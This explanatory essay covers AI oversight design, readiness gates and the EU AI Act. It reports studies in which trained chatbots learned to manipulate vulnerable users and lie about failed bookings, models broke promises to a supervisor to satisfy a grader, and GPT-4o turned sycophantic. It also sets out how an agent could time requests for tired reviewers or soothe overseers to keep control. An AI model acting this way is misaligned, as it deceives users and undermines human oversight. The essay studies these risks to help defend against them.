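Some software has to detect when a user is approving too fast, and it should be separate from the agent asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, which is why OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate agent. Anthropic also hides the working agent's explanations from its checker, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. Both arguments also apply to judging whether the user is ready, because an agent that needs approval has an incentive to rate a careless user as ready and a sceptical one as tired.

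An agent could also misuse an accurate estimate of a person's readiness. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose its timing accordingly. If a fresh reviewer catches 80% of harmful changes and a tired one catches 5%, waiting for the tired one raises the chance of getting a harmful change through from 20% to 95%. An agent could learn to do this without planning it if developers train it on users' approvals, which tends to reinforce any habit that wins more of them, including asking at the end of the day.

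A safer design would put a separate service between the agent and the reviewer. The service would estimate the reviewer's state from their recent speed and performance on canaries, and perhaps from the agent's recent errors, as in Yan and colleagues' model. It would use this estimate to decide when to deliver the agent's request and in what form, but would send the agent only the reviewer's answer. It should also return answers at fixed intervals, because an agent that can see how quickly each approval arrives can work out the reviewer's state for itself.

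Separation doesn't make the estimate accurate, and a company that sells both the agent and the service has an incentive to find its customers' employees unready, so the reviewer should be able to see and challenge the estimate. The service should also control only requests from the agent. A reviewer should be able to stop the agent with a command that bypasses the service, for the reasons Carey gave in the off-switch debate.

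### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring such a command. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

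- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

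The Act treats an overseer's readiness as the responsibility of designers and employers. It doesn't require the system to check that the overseer is alert, even when they press the stop button. A provider could probably add a comprehension question before an approval. It would have much more trouble defending a system that ignored a stop command because the overseer seemed tired, although the Act's word "proportionate" leaves some room for argument. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state also matters, because halting an agent halfway through a database change could leave the data worse off than finishing the change or never starting it.

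The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group, so the company with the one-second reviewer would usually have no duty under Article 14.

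The Act requires a second reviewer for one use, identifying people remotely from their face or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The benefit depends on how carefully each reviewer looks. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, while two who each catch 5%, like the testers after their fiftieth prompt, would catch less than 10%.

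## Chatbots that learned which users they could manipulate

An agent that could detect when its reviewer was tired could benefit from waiting for that moment. The most direct experiments so far on whether training produces this kind of behaviour used chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward them for it, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

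### Training on thumbs up

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, rating the chatbot's replies and in some tasks writing the user's next message. In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the researchers picked out the ones with the best and worst ratings. A method called KTO then adjusted the model to make replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely. The next round started from the adjusted model.

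The conversations began from about 128,000 situations of four kinds:

| Task | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink or gamble | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a flight, hotel or table | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
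| Advice on a risky choice | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful replies became common within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only strengthen replies the model happens to produce, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones in most of the tasks. Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size, changed in the same way.

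### Two users in a hundred

At first every simulated user gave ratings like these. That is implausible for the therapy task, since many people would value hearing an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user. The profiles described the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them. It still did so when the profiles didn't call them gullible.

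A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose good advice earns 1 point from 98% of users and 0 from the other 2%, while encouragement earns the reverse. A chatbot that always gives good advice averages 0.98, one that always encourages averages 0.02, and one that gives each group the response it prefers averages 1. That is only 0.02 more than honest advice earns, but the ratings don't penalize the chatbot for treating the groups differently.

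The chatbot had to infer from a profile which users were easily led, much as a readiness gate infers which people are tired or distracted. If the same system also chooses what to say to those people, and training rewards it for what they do next, it has everything the chatbot needed to learn which users it could manipulate.

The users in the experiment were programs, and Williams and colleagues concede that their simulation of the risky-choice task was unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real human raters about factual and coding questions, which makes the general effect more believable. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. This result is relevant to handing back control because a system that kept its overseer unready would collect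 most of its reward later.

### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task.

The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task, where the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never suspect that the remark about the weather was manipulative. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from borderline ones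 that got through.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often barely changed after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as the original model's. This is probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety training improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot stayed almost as harmful.

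When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning privately, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. They note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a readiness check could give "the driver needs to rest" as its reason whether or not it was acting in the driver's interest, so that explanation is poor evidence that it is.

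### Evidence from real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

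This is the closest parallel in a deployed product to the training that Williams and colleagues simulated. In both cases, the usual tests missed the harm. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people, but it had seen the model's memory of a user sometimes make the sycophancy worse.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for related harms: conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Among severe cases, the most common kind was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs up than average.

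Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's words in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of those people said they regretted it. But ratings were above average when people had come to believe something false, since they mostly still believed it. People give lower ratings when they notice harm. An overseer who has gradually stopped paying attention would probably not notice, so a system can't rely on satisfaction ratings to detect the problem.

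Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. Choosing replies by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. That is better than one would expect from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it means such training may do little to correct the problem.

Companion apps come closest to keeping someone who is trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 real farewells and found that the apps answered 37% of them with tactics such as guilt or hints at what the user would miss. In experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The messages alone don't show whether the apps learned these replies from users' responses or the companies scripted them.

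None of these products is a readiness gate, and there appears to be no published case of a deployed gate that learned to keep its overseer unready. One reason may be that most existing gates use fixed signals and so can't learn to do this, unlike the talking cars that Feng describes.

### Siding with the grader

In much of the training of current models, a program called a *grader* scores each answer, and no users are involved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models learn to do what their developers want or whatever they expect the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

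To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The researchers used models from early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

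| Share of promises broken | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early on and 78 points later. The grader's influence also grew on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law relative to one another changed much less. A second check used a model whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points on average and the cheating model's by 86.

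All the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the models the public uses have had safety training. The results are still a warning to anyone who plans to make a gate safe by grading it on good behaviour. A model that keeps its overseer alert because the grader rewards doing so may stop when it expects a different reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, recommends checking for this periodically during training as well as after release.

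### Showing people the machine's picture of them

A chatbot that treats people differently must hold some information about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) inferred users' age, gender, education and social status from the internal activity of an open language model. They built a dashboard that showed users these guesses and let them make corrections. In a test with 19 people, the guesses were 78% accurate after six turns of conversation. The dashboard had mixed effects on trust and made some people uneasy about their privacy.

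In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions of its user. This worked better than asking the model directly. One of their examples is an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoders' descriptions also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers altered its internal activity, which suggests that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

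*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes to go further with a "Latent Mirror" that would let people suppress one of the model's assumptions about them and compare its replies before and after. Nobody has tested this as a product, but it would suit the problem Williams and colleagues found, because an assistant that soothes only the people it assumes are suggestible should change its messages when that assumption is suppressed.

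A readiness gate would need to limit users' right to correct the system's picture of them. Users should be able to correct a wrong age, but a drowsy driver who could set their own readiness to 0.9 could bypass the gate. Even an accurate display can show the driver that their readiness is 0.5, but not that it would have been 0.9 if the car had spoken to them differently.

### A gate that follows its rule and still fails

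A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An automated lorry has an assistant that talks to the driver, and the whole system is trained on one score. The system earns 10 points an hour while it is in control and 8 after a handback, perhaps because it drives more smoothly than the driver. Its gate hands back control only if the driver's readiness is at least 0.8. Before a planned handback, the assistant can ask the driver to look at the roadworks ahead, or say that everything is fine and there is nothing to do.

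| Message | Driver's readiness | Gate | Points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the driver alert | 0.9 | Opens | 8 |
| Soothes the driver | 0.5 | Stays shut | 10 |

Training on this score favours the soothing message by two points an hour. An inspector who checked only the gate's decisions would find nothing wrong, because the gate follows its rule, the readiness estimate is accurate, and keeping control is the right decision while the driver is unready.

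Moving the threshold removes this incentive only when it also stops the driver's state from affecting the decision. At 0.5 or below, the gate opens after either message, and above 0.9 it opens after neither, so the system gets the same reward whatever it tells the driver. At thresholds in between, the driver's state does affect the decision, but the incentive remains. A driver who can always take the wheel is better protected, but one who has just been told that everything is fine has little reason to take it.

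### Removing the incentive

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the system for staying in control. If it earned 9 points an hour either way, neither message would score higher. But the reward for keeping control is seldom explicit. Points for speed, for fewer complaints about interruptions or for lower labour costs can all favour keeping control, as salaries did in Yan and colleagues' simulation. An exact balance is also fragile. If the system loses just 0.1 points by handing back control, the soothing message scores higher again. Carey found the same weakness in rewarding a robot exactly enough to accept shutdown. Giving more points for handbacks would reward the system for making drivers look ready, which Feng's point about prompts suggests can be easy.

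*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a machine that chooses whether to act or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If their rewards are linked in a particular way, any extra autonomy that benefits the machine cannot harm the person. The lorry's rewards are not linked in this way, because the system gains from a message that leaves the driver less able to take over.

A designer could also reward the system for the driver's readiness. If the system earns an extra *r* points an hour multiplied by readiness, the alerting message is worth 8 + 0.9*r* and the soothing one 10 + 0.5*r*, so the alerting message scores higher once *r* is above 5. But the system would then earn points for anything that raises measured readiness, so the measurement should come from something hard to fake, such as how well the driver handles an occasional unannounced practice takeover. An assistant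 rewarded this way might also pester the driver all day.

A separately trained estimator, like the one suggested for AI agents, wouldn't help the lorry driver, because the estimate in the example was already correct. It would be more useful if the system that benefits from the message didn't choose it. The lorry could use a fixed set of messages that its makers have already tested on drivers, though these couldn't be tailored as well to each person.

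Logs that the overseer can open would help show what the system did. They should record each message, the readiness estimate before and after it, and the gate's decision. The system's own explanations are less useful, given how readily the therapy chatbot produced justifications for its behavior. Drivers can't easily examine a log while the system is soothing them, so someone else should review it later and compare many drivers to see which messages tend to come before a fall in readiness.

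The best evidence would come from testing whether people become less ready the longer they use the system. A decline wouldn't prove manipulation, because skills fade under honest automation too, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, so the test needs a comparison group whose assistant uses fixed messages. It should also measure how often the system sends soothing messages separately from how much those messages lower readiness, because frequency may not predict effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India.

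The outcome measured must be how well the person performs when taking over. OpenAI's 2025 trial in effect measured whether people liked the model, and they did. OpenAI later said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement for a chatbot, but an overseer can be satisfied for years with a machine that never interrupts them.

Averages could still hide the harm if a system affects only a few people. Suppose 80% of drivers normally pass a practice takeover. If the assistant lowers this to 70% for everyone, a test would need about 290 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it lowers the pass rate from 80% to 20% for only 2% of drivers, the overall rate falls by 1.2 points, and the test would need about 18,000 drivers in each group. A test of only the affected drivers would need about ten in each group.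 Testers therefore need to recruit the people most likely to be susceptible, such as those who already rely heavily on the assistant, and compare each driver's results with that driver's own earlier ones.
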